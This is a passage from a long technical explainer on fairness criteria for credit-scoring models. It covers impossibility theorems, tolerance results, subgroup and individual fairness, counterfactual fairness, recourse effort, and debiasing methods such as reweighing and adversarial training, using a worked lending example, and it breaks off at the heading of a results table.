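Chouldechova showed that this conflict follows from the arithmetic of any yes-or-no decision. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the repayment rate among its approved members. Out of N applicants, the lender approves N × p × TPR who repay and N × (1 − p) × FPR who default. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

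(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Rearranging gives the identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In group A of the worked example, the base rate is 75% and 80% of approved applicants repay, so the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.72. In group B, the base rate is 60% and 72.9% of approved applicants repay, so the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.373 × 0.85 = 0.475. Both results match the false positive rates in the table of outcomes.

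The first factor is the odds of repayment, which are 3 in group A and 1.5 in group B. If the lender had the same PPV and the same true positive rate in both groups, group A's false positive rate would have to be twice group B's. If it instead gave group B the same error rates as group A, it would approve 576 repayers and 288 defaulters in group B, so only 67% of its borrowers there would repay, compared with 80% in group A.

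Refusing 250 of group B's middle applicants would restore predictive parity, but it would cut that group's true positive rate from 85% to 60% and its false positive rate from 47.5% to 22.5%. The gap with group A would grow from 11 to 36 points in the true positive rate and from 24.5 to 49.5 points in the false positive rate.

A lender can avoid the conflict this identity creates only in extreme cases. For example, if none of its borrowers default, the false positive rate is zero and the PPV is 100% in both groups, whatever the base rates. The lender in the worked example cannot ensure this, because every applicant has some chance of defaulting.

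### Scores instead of decisions

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers calibration within groups and two conditions it calls balance. One balance condition requires repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for defaulters. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

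A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of its repayers and y the average score of its defaulters. Then p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which means that

y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x).

For group A this is y = 3(1 − x), and for group B it is y = 1.5(1 − x). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, and both equations then hold only when x = 1 and y = 0. Every repayer would then score 1 and every defaulter 0. In the worked example, repayers average 0.804 in group A and 0.69 in group B, while defaulters average 0.588 and 0.465.

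If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and the lender could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such a score is not very informative. They also point out that their theorem applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms, so a loan officer who estimates risks faces the same conflict.

### Conflicts in pairs

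When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration each conflict with the other two. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to equalized odds and calibration because equal error rates at every threshold imply equal average scores.

To see why demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds, write a group's approval rate as

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

If both groups have the same error rates, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), where TPR is the share of repayers approved and FPR is the share of defaulters approved. When base rates differ, that product is zero only if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with an imaginary bank that screens mortgage applications. Among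 the applicants, one-third of experienced workers repay on time, compared with one-tenth of young workers. The bank can equalize both approval rates and error rates by approving 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, but its screening then does nothing to separate repayers from defaulters. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before enforcing equal approval rates.

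Demographic parity conflicts with calibration because calibrated scores must average 0.75 in group A and 0.6 in group B, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. Their approval rates therefore cannot match at every threshold, although they can match at a particular one. For instance, the lender approves everybody at a threshold of 0.3.

### How far the criteria must fail

These theorems show that at least one criterion must fail, but not by how much. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation for the size of the failures. The equation assumes that the score is calibrated overall, meaning that among all applicants with a given score, the share who repay equals that score. The score need not be calibrated within each group.

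The equation adds up three gaps between the groups:

- the gap in repayers' average scores
- the gap in defaulters' average scores
- the gap in repayment rates among people with the same score, or miscalibration

Each gap has a weight, which is larger when it concerns many people and when both groups are well represented among them. The weighted sum always equals

mean squared error × (B's share of repayers − B's share of defaulters).

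The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where repayment counts as 1 and default as 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the "total unfairness budget".

In the worked example, the mean squared error is 0.1665. Group B makes up 44.4% of repayers and 61.5% of defaulters, so one side of the equation is 0.1665 × (0.444 − 0.615), or about −0.0285. On the other side, group B's repayers score 0.114 less than group A's on average, with a weight of 0.1667, and its defaulters score 0.123 less, with a weight of 0.0769. Miscalibration is zero, so the sum is −0.0190 − 0.0095, which is also −0.0285.

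The next table applies the equation to two other scores. The redlining lender's score uses only the applicant's neighbourhood, and the second score gives everyone the overall repayment rate of 0.675.

| Score | Mean squared error | Repayers' gap | Defaulters' gap | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1665 | −0.0190 | −0.0095 | 0 | −0.0285 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.1989 | −0.0208 | −0.0132 | 0 | −0.0340 |
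| 0.675 for everyone | 0.2194 | 0 | 0 | −0.0375 | −0.0375 |

The neighbourhood score is less accurate, so its total is larger. Giving everyone the same score eliminates both gaps in average scores, but it introduces miscalibration and increases the total again. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together in the sense that reducing accuracy adds to the total, while a change that keeps accuracy the same can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another.

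The total doesn't measure how badly the lender treats group B, because a negative figure doesn't always mean that group B is worse off. The negative figures in the first two rows mean that group B's members get lower scores than members of group A with the same outcome. The negative figure in the last row means that group B repays less often than its score predicts, so the error favours group B over group A. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, as Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge, so the total can be small even when the gaps are large.

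They tested the equation on COMPAS and three other standard data sets, including one of German loans. As they gave their models more inputs, accuracy improved and the total fell almost exactly as predicted. They then tried established methods for making models fairer. On the COMPAS data, those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to raise the total. As they increased the penalty on a model for gaps in average scores, those gaps shrank, but miscalibration grew by more.

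The conflict depends partly on treating the outcome as yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give a case with a continuous outcome where an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced, although the groups' average outcomes differ. In lending, the outcome could be the share of a loan that the borrower repays. Suppose this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the model's inputs show only whether it will be more than half. The model then predicts 0.75 or 0.25. If group A is more common in the upper half but the groups are otherwise alike, both criteria hold. Real lenders never know for certain which half a borrower will fall into. The conflict returns if one group's share of borrowers rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average predictions differ by no more than the outcomes themselves.

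### Small violations

All these theorems rule out exact equality, which few regulators or lenders demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, investigated what becomes possible if small gaps are acceptable. They first considered both error rates and accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to t, and the base rates differ by d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

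4t/d − 4t²/d².

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and the worked example's 15-point gap, the share is 89%, but this includes pairs of error rates that no lender would want, such as those from approving loans by lottery.

They used a computer to count the combinations on a grid for predictive parity and both error rates. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

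The lender in the worked example can meet a 5-point tolerance on all three criteria, but doing so is expensive. The most profitable way is to approve roughly 460 of the 600 people in group A who score 0.9, all 300 people in group B who score 0.9, and roughly 60 of the people in group B who score 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 460 | 360 |
| True positive rate | 55.2% | 51.0% |
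| False positive rate | 18.4% | 13.5% |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 90% | 85% |

The lender's earnings fall from 860 units to 620. The lender also refuses 140 of the safest applicants in group A while approving riskier ones in group B, so it no longer holds individuals to one standard. The number of loans falls by almost half, which fits another finding by Bell and colleagues, that the criteria are easier to reconcile when there are fewer places to fill.

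Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets, covering 16 prediction tasks. For lists of various lengths, they checked whether any selection in which 30% of the people were chosen wrongly would roughly satisfy all three criteria. Such selections existed at every length in Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted. They existed only for lists of up to 55% of the population in American data on long commutes, where rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups. None existed in data on a Ukrainian exam in German, in which 27% of rural and 9% of urban students succeeded.

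These searches used the actual outcomes to decide whom to select. They show that suitable selections exist, which a fair model requires, but this is far from enough because a lender has to choose before it knows who will repay. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved that the criteria can hold almost exactly only if prediction is almost perfect or base rates are almost equal. The two results are consistent because a tolerance of 5 points is large compared with a base-rate gap of 15.

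In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) go further and argue that developers should keep all the conflicting criteria. In their view, each criterion reflects a moral position that some people hold, and dropping one to remove the contradiction leaves those people unrepresented. They propose setting tolerances for the inconsistency. Their argument is a good reason to report every criterion, but a lender still needs a way to decide what to do when no affordable rule meets all the tolerances.

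### Base rates that respond to decisions

The theorems also take base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop this assumption. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying a tax, and an algorithm then judges from imperfect evidence whether they did. Complying costs some people more than others. A person complies if the cost is no more than

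r × (TPR − FPR),

where r is the value of a favourable decision and TPR − FPR is how much complying improves the chance of getting one.

An institution can use this response to reconcile the criteria. It first adjusts its decisions to equalize error rates across groups. It then changes the stakes, r, separately for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. Predictive parity follows because the groups now have equal base rates and equal error rates.

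Equalising compliance between groups may require unequal stakes, meaning that a favourable decision is worth more to one group than to the other. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the costs of complying follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. Suppose that complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points, and that the decision is worth 1 to everyone. Then 69% of the first group comply, but only 31% of the second. To bring the second group up to 69%, the institution would have to make a favourable decision worth 3 to that group. Penn and Patty prove that equal stakes cannot equalise compliance when costs are higher throughout one group's distribution, as here. In other cases they can, though sometimes only by discouraging people from complying.

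This approach suits taxes or conditions for receiving benefits, where people can change their behaviour in advance, but not predictions based on a criminal record, which nobody can change. Lending is a doubtful case, since borrowers repay after the decision and many default because they lose income, not by choice.

Penn and Patty also describe a proposal by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar to satisfy the criteria at separate stages. The lender keeps a calibrated score but uses it to make decisions with equal error rates across groups. This does not conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to the score. Chouldechova's identity implies that the decisions will still generally fail predictive parity.

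### No complete checklist

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that a lender cannot show its model is fair by satisfying a finite list of criteria, whether exactly or within small tolerances. They consider criteria that compare an average between two groups, such as the average number of approvals per applicant. If the groups' data differ in any way, then however many of these criteria a model satisfies, it always violates another. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

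A finite number of averages cannot fully describe data that can take infinitely many values. Suppose a lender compares only the share of each group that scores at least 0.6. If 600 of the 1,000 people in one group score 0.9 and 300 score 0.6, while in the other group of 1,000 these numbers are reversed, both shares are 90% and the comparison misses the difference. A second comparison, at 0.9, detects it. If only three scores are possible, matching shares at both thresholds mean that the distributions are identical. With a continuous score, two groups can match at any finite number of thresholds and still have different distributions between those thresholds.

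The theorem's standard is very demanding because every statistical difference between the groups violates some criterion, even a difference with no moral importance. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. A finite list of criteria can be enough for a limited purpose, such as checking every criterion that can be built from a fixed set of averages. In the COMPAS data, the undetected part of the difference between the races became too small to measure after only two criteria, although these were mathematically optimal criteria and not the familiar tests of fairness. The theorem also does not cover criteria that compare individuals or depend on causes.

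### Which criteria fairness requires

The conflict is a problem for fairness only if fairness requires each of the conflicting criteria. Researchers on educational and employment tests were already debating this question in the 1960s and 1970s, when they found that their own definitions of fairness could not all be met at once.

The worked example gives some reason to doubt that fairness requires every criterion. The lender knows each applicant's true risk and applies one threshold to everyone, yet it fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Anyone who thinks this lender acts fairly has to conclude that fairness requires none of the three. In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden used an example about coin tosses to argue similarly that, of the familiar statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. The legal philosopher Deborah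 Hellman is more inclined to see error rates as relevant to fairness. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a decision-maker should believe about people, while error rates have more to do with how it should treat them.

Hedden's argument is strongest when the risks are known and nobody disputes how they arose. But real scores are estimates, and unequal error rates can be a sign of poor information about one group. If earlier mistreatment caused some of group B's defaults, a critic can reasonably object to the lender's decisions without claiming that the score is wrong. Chouldechova regards fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. She warns that a tool can satisfy a chosen criterion and still harm some groups more than others, depending on how people use it.

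## Fairness to individuals and to small groups

The criteria so far compare averages over a few large groups, and an average can hide how a lender treats people within a group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case in which a lender receives equal numbers of applications from Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and approves only the Black men and the white women.

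| Approval rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can approve applicants at equal rates by race and by sex while refusing every Black woman and every white man. If repayment is unrelated to race and sex, the lender's error rates are also equal by race and by sex. No lender would write such a rule, but Kearns and colleagues found similar unfairness to subgroups in models trained on real data with standard machine-learning methods.

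### Combined groups

An auditor could check every combination of protected attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten in each. An auditor also cannot require equality for every possible set of people. In the worked example, the lender refuses 90 members of group B who would have repaid. Those 90 people form a set with an approval rate of zero, and any lender that refuses people who would have repaid has such a set.

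Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule based on protected attributes can pick out, such as "Black and female". Their criterion, subgroup fairness, requires that for every such group

(group's share of applicants) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. For the Black women in the table, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Another version compares false positive rates and weights each group by its share of defaulters among all applicants.

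The weights stop chance differences in tiny groups from counting as violations, but they also weaken the protection for those groups. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the worked example included 20 members of a religious minority, and the lender refused them all. The overall approval rate is about 80%, so the left-hand side would be 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which is within a tolerance of 0.01.

Finding the worst-treated group is also hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can do it in every case. A practical approach, based on their proof, is to train a second model to predict the lender's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the lender approves half of its applicants and this model predicts more than half of the decisions correctly, it has found a group that the lender treats differently. The model must be able to combine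 attributes. In the case above, a logistic regression with one weight for race and one for sex would set both weights to zero and find nothing.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to scores. Its criterion, multicalibration, requires a score to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap and need not involve protected attributes, but each must have some minimum size.

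A loop of checks and corrections can produce such a score. The redlining lender, for example, scores everyone in North 0.78 and everyone in South 0.48. Suppose that applicants whose true chance of repaying is 0.9 or 0.6 have all paid their bills on time for two years, and that those at 0.3 have not. The collection of groups is on-time payers, late payers, group A and group B. The loop goes through each group, one score at a time, and corrects any score that differs from the actual repayment rate of the group members who have it by more than the tolerance, here 5 percentage points.

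| People checked | Number | Share who repay | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-time payers who score 0.48 | 350 | 66% | Raise to 0.66 |
| Late payers who score 0.48 | 350 | 30% | Lower to 0.30 |
| On-time payers who score 0.78 | 1,250 | 80% | None |
| Late payers who score 0.78 | 50 | 30% | Lower to 0.30 |

After these corrections, every check passes, including those for groups A and B. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves the same people as it would with its original, detailed score. Group B's approval rate rises from 40% back to 70%, and the lender's earnings rise from 728 units back to 860.

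The loop always ends because each correction makes the scores more accurate, reducing the total squared error, which cannot fall below zero. Moving the scores of n people by δ, to the rate at which they repay, reduces this error by n × δ². The first correction in the table reduces it by 350 × 0.18², or about 11. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that a lender could correct any existing model in this way with almost no loss of accuracy.

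Small samples limit what the loop can achieve. Among 20 people with a true repayment rate of 60%, the observed rate has a standard error of 11 points, so the loop could easily change a score that was right. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes nearly 400 people with the same score in the same group. Each correction also determines what the loop checks next, which makes it easier to mistake noise for a pattern. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with a technique from privacy research that limits how much each check reveals about the data. The sample size required for their guarantee grows slowly with the number of groups, but it increases about 45-fold when the tolerance is halved and almost threefold when the minimum group size is halved.

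Multicalibration also depends on correct records, as its inventors acknowledge, and it can do harm when the records are wrong. When the lender's staff recorded one in five of group B's repayers as defaulters, a model that could not tell the groups apart gave all the middle applicants a score of about 0.53, and the lender approved them. The loop would compare that score with group B's recorded repayment rate of 48% and lower it for group B alone, so the lender would refuse 400 people. The score would also depend on group membership, which raises the problem of disparate treatment.

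### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare individuals instead of groups. Their criterion, individual fairness, requires similar people to receive similar decisions. For a decision to approve or refuse, it says that for every pair of applicants x and y,

|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where d is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose of the decision. The criterion uses probabilities because the lender may decide some cases by lottery.

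An ordinary threshold can violate this criterion. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their chances of repaying. Applicants at 0.6 and 0.3 are then 0.3 apart, but the lender in the worked example approves everyone at 0.6 and no one at 0.3. The most profitable rule that satisfies the criterion approves everyone at 0.9, a random 70% of those at 0.6 and a random 40% of those at 0.3. This rule lowers the lender's earnings from 860 units to 754. If applicants at 0.3 were instead at a distance of 1 from everyone at 0.6 and 0.9, the original threshold would satisfy the criterion.

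The verdict therefore depends on the distance, which someone has to choose. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They concede that justifying the assumption that a suitable distance is available is one of the hardest parts of their approach. One practical difficulty is that similarity depends on the purpose. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who may have a similar risk of stroke.

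The greater difficulty is moral. Suppose a broker steered one borrower into an expensive subprime loan, on which she defaulted, while a similar borrower got a prime loan and repaid it. The two now differ widely in predicted risk, but they are similar in how they would have done with equal treatment. Choosing between these measures of similarity means deciding whether a lender may hold the default against her, which is the question a definition of fairness was supposed to answer. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal by Ilvento to include a human arbiter, but the arbiter would face the same choice.

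*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that individual fairness also does little to constrain how people who differ a lot are treated. If distance is measured as the difference in risk, a lender would satisfy it by approving none of the applicants at 0.9, 30% of those at 0.6 and 60% of those at 0.3.

### If the applicant's race were different

Another approach compares each applicant with a hypothetical version of the same person. A decision is counterfactually fair, according to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to a different group:

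P(approved if in A | applicant's actual record and group) = P(approved if in B | applicant's actual record and group)

Anything that group membership influences may change in the hypothetical case, while everything else stays fixed. To work out what would change, an analyst needs a causal diagram. This one is based on an example by Kusner and colleagues, and each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

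```
group                ──┐
employer's prejudice ──┼──> employment ──> repayment
qualifications       ──┘
```

Suppose that qualified people get jobs unless they belong to group B and the employer is prejudiced. If a qualified member of group B is out of work, the analyst infers that the hidden cause is a prejudiced employer. The analyst then changes her group to A, keeps her qualifications and the employer's prejudice the same, and traces the effects. She would have a job and be more likely to repay. A lender that refuses her because she is unemployed therefore fails the test, while one that considers only qualifications passes because her group does not affect them.

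Even a perfect predictor of repayment can be unfair, because group membership affects who gets hired, which in turn affects who repays. Correcting for this faces one of the same objections as equal approval rates, because approving a loan does not give an applicant the job she needs to repay it.

Withholding race from a model does not guarantee counterfactual fairness and can prevent it. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, as do drivers of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that considers only the colour of the car overcharges members of that race. If it also knows each driver's race, it can separate the two reasons for choosing red.

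In practice, race and sex may influence nearly every input. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students from their earlier grades and entrance-test scores, which they believed race and sex had affected. In one solution, they predicted those earlier grades and scores from race and sex, then used only the differences between the actual and predicted values as inputs. The typical error in predicted first-year grades was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that included them with the grades and scores. The new predictions were only modestly less accurate, but the claim that they were fair depended on the researchers' own causal model.

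### What the diagram takes for granted

It is unclear what changing a person's race would involve. Changing the name on an application changes only the race that a lender perceives. Being born into another race could change a person's neighbourhood, school and income, and perhaps so much else that the result would not be the same person. Race may also consist partly of how other people treat someone, in which case nobody could change a person's race while holding that treatment fixed. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge the controversy but defend treating race as a cause. They argue that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together.

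People also disagree about which causal paths are unfair, which the diagram itself doesn't show. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes path-specific versions of the criterion, which allow a protected attribute to affect the decision through some paths but not others. A lender might accept the path through income and block the one through neighbourhood. But if discrimination by employers lowered the applicant's income, a critic would block that path as well.

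Finally, data cannot fully confirm a causal diagram and its equations. Suppose that half of each group has a job, and that this would remain true even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random. Group membership might make no difference to anyone's employment. Or switching groups might give a job to everyone who lacks one and take away the job of everyone who has one. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, but a lender that relies on employment is fair to everybody under the first and to nobody under the second. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions generally cannot be fully tested. They suggest treating causal models as provisional and, where several are plausible, seeking decisions that are approximately fair under all of them.

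### The effort needed to win approval

A refused applicant cannot change their race, but may be able to change other things. Recourse means the steps that would turn a refusal into an approval. American lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal, but a reason such as "too much debt" doesn't show how much debt the applicant must pay off to be approved.

Applicants with equal scores can need different amounts of effort to get approved. Suppose two applicants each have a weighted sum of −0.4 in a logistic regression, which gives a score of about 0.4, and need a sum of 0 to reach the threshold of 0.5. Paying off $1,000 of card debt adds 0.1 to the sum, and so does earning an extra $100 a month. One applicant owes $4,000 and can pay it from savings. The other has no card debt and must earn another $400 a month, which may be impossible for someone caring for young children.

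The changes an applicant makes can also affect one another. A pay rise automatically lowers the ratio of debt to income, so counting the two as separate tasks overstates the effort. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) warns that measures that ignore such links give wrong estimates of how much the effort differs between people.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) defines effort as the smallest feasible change, by a weighted measure, that would win approval. The researchers studied 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. About 93% of both women and men repaid without falling 90 days behind, and their average credit scores were similar. The researchers trained models to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity. Under each criterion, the women the model would refuse needed more effort than the men it would refuse.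 When the researchers also trained the models to reduce this gap, it shrank by about 60% at the strongest setting, with little change in accuracy. When the measure of effort included causal links, the gap shrank by more than 90%, but the AUC fell and expected losses rose.

The evidence has limits. Everyone in the data had received a mortgage, so the "refused" applicants are borrowers whom the model would have turned down. The gap also varied widely across the study's five runs. In a logistic regression, if the same change takes the same effort for everyone and there are no limits on what people can change, the effort needed depends only on how far a score falls below the threshold. The gap by that measure means that refused women had lower scores on average than refused men, since women and men with the same score would need the same effort.

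The weights used to measure the effort of each change matter as much as the distance measure does in individual fairness. Fang and colleagues calculated five plans for one applicant with an income of $92,000. All five included finding a co-borrower and slightly reducing debt and loan size. One also required about $7,000 more income and a credit score 14 points higher, while another required $99,000 more income and a score 6 points higher. The method rated these two plans as almost equal in effort, but few applicants would agree.

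Fang and colleagues do not treat an effort gap as proof of unfairness, because members of one group may be riskier. The average can also move in a misleading direction, because it covers only refused applicants. If the lender in the worked example raises its threshold to 0.9, refused applicants must raise their weighted sums by an average of 2.1 in group A and 2.3 in group B. If the lender then approves all 400 members of group B who score 0.6, only those who score 0.3 are still refused, and the group's average rises to 3.0. Group B now appears to face a greater burden, although 400 of its members have gained a loan and nobody in the group has lost one.

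## Changing the training data or the training objective

A lender whose model fails a fairness criterion can change the training records (pre-processing) or the objective that the fitting procedure minimises (in-processing). Either way, the lender has to know or estimate which group each past borrower belonged to, even if the finished model never receives that information.

### Reweighing

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, leaves the records as they are but makes some of them count for more than others. Each record gets the weight

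P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome),

where the probabilities are shares of the training records. The top line is how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom line is how common it really is. In the worked example, half of the applicants belong to group A and 67.5% of all applicants repay. If group and repayment were unrelated, group A's repayers would make up 33.75% of the records. They actually make up 37.5%, so each gets a weight of 0.9. The weights are 1.3 for group A's defaulters, 1.125 for group B's repayers and 0.8125 for group B's defaulters. In the weighted records, both groups have a base rate of 67.5%.

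The method is meant to achieve demographic parity, on the reasoning that a model has no basis for treating groups differently if its training records show no difference between them. The table shows the scores that two models would learn from the weighted records, one that uses each applicant's group as an input and one that doesn't.

| True chance of repaying | Group known: A | Group known: B | Group unknown: everyone |
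|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

At a threshold of 0.5, reweighing changes no decisions in either model, so the approval rates stay at 90% and 70%. Equal base rates in the records therefore do not guarantee equal approval rates. For the model that knows the group, reweighing multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.69 in group A and by 1.38 in group B. This is equivalent to keeping the original scores and requiring 0.59 from group A and 0.42 from group B, and no decision changes because nobody in the example has a chance of repaying between those two figures. The new scores are no longer calibrated, since members of group B who score 0.68 repay only 60% of the time.

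If the model isn't given the group, reweighing affects its predictions through proxies. The bank account in the earlier example is more common in group B but unrelated to repayment within either group. In the raw records, account holders repay slightly less often than other people. In the weighted records the two rates are equal, so a model without better inputs no longer gives account holders lower scores. But a model that also has the original score gives the account no weight when trained on the raw records, and reweighing makes it reward this proxy. Among people with a 0.6 chance of repaying, account holders now score 0.62 and everyone else 0.58, because account holders are more likely to belong to group B.

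Reweighing also removes the whole gap in recorded repayment, whatever caused it. When the lender's staff recorded one in five of group B's repayers as defaulters, those errors accounted for less than half of the recorded gap. After reweighing, a model that uses group membership as an input gives group B's middle applicants a score of 0.62 and group A's 0.44. The lender now approves the 400 people in group B whom it had wrongly refused, but it refuses 300 people in group A who are just as likely to repay.

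Some published results look much better than this. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) analysed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, using surnames and postcodes to identify a marginalised group. Compared with a plain logistic regression, reweighing raised that group's adverse impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 1.1 points, from 0.734 to 0.723. The neural network in the same study had an AUC of 0.792 and a ratio of 0.58, so a lender already using it would lose about 7 points of AUC by switching to the reweighed model.

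There are also reasons to doubt the figures themselves. Alcarva reports a 5.7-point gap in approval rates and the ratio of 0.67, which together imply that the logistic regression approves about 12% of the marginalised group and 17% of other applicants. Only 15.2% of applicants defaulted, so a model that refused so many could be right for at most about a third of all applicants, yet its reported accuracy is 78.5%. Its mean squared error is 0.162, which is worse than the 0.129 that the lender would get by assigning every applicant the average risk. The study also describes the model as blind to group membership but lists a large coefficient for it. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the study is poor evidence that reweighing requires little sacrifice.

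Reversing the recorded group in some training records is a cruder way to weaken the link between group and outcome. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026) searches over the share of records to reverse, from 10% to 100%, together with the settings of a random forest. The developer then picks from a set of models that balance accuracy and equal approval rates differently.

### Removing the group from the inputs

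Other pre-processing methods rewrite the inputs so that they no longer reveal the group. The disparate impact remover, introduced in 2015, works on one input at a time. It replaces each value with one that depends on the applicant's rank within their own group, so that both groups end up with the same distribution. If the lender in the worked example treats its score this way, it can no longer distinguish the applicant three-quarters of the way down group A, who has a 0.6 chance of repaying, from the applicant at the same position in group B, who has a 0.3 chance.

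Fair representation learning rewrites all the inputs together. In a version that Richard Zemel and colleagues published in 2013, an encoder describes each applicant as a blend of a few typical applicants, called prototypes. Training minimises

a × (gap between the groups' average blends) + b × (information lost about applicants) + c × (error in predicting repayment),

where the developer chooses a, b and c. If the blends reveal nothing about the group, any model that uses only the blends will approve both groups at the same rate.

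Ideally, such features would guarantee equal error rates too. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, only useless features can do both. Their argument extends the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds to any features a model might use, and it also limits features that are only roughly fair. For a decision to approve or refuse, the limit in each group is

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

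In group B of the worked example, TPR − FPR is 37.5 points. To keep it that high, the lender must accept gaps totaling at least 0.15 × 37.5, or 5.6 points. Its actual gaps are 20 points in approval rates and 24.5 in false positive rates, so the theorem does not rule out much smaller gaps.

Existing methods don't make good use of that room. Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder on COMPAS and two sets of American income data. Most of the resulting features fell well short of the limit, so they had lost more predictive information than their level of fairness required. A bank also can't expect one set of features to serve all its products. Whether error rates are equal depends on the outcome being predicted, so features that equalise them for credit cards may not do so for mortgages.

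### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses two models. The first predicts repayment. The second, the adversary, receives the first model's output and tries to guess the applicant's group. After each batch of records, the adversary adjusts its weights to guess better, while the first model adjusts its own to reduce

error in predicting repayment − λ × adversary's error in guessing the group.

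The minus sign rewards the first model for making the adversary fail, and λ sets the size of the reward. With the original scores in the worked example, an adversary that guessed group A for everyone who scored 0.9 and group B for everyone else would be right 65% of the time. If training succeeds, the adversary does no better than a coin toss.

The fairness criterion depends on what the adversary receives. If it receives only the score, it fails to predict an applicant's group when both groups have the same distribution of scores, which is demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, it fails when the two groups' score distributions match among repayers and among defaulters, which is equalized odds.

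Closing one gap this way can widen another. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training on three standard data sets: Adult (which records whether Americans had high incomes), COMPAS, and the Taiwanese credit-card data. In the table, "approval" means a favourable prediction (a high income, no reoffending or no default), and all gaps are in percentage points.

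| Data and attribute | Approval gap: before | Approval gap: after | True positive gap: before | True positive gap: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
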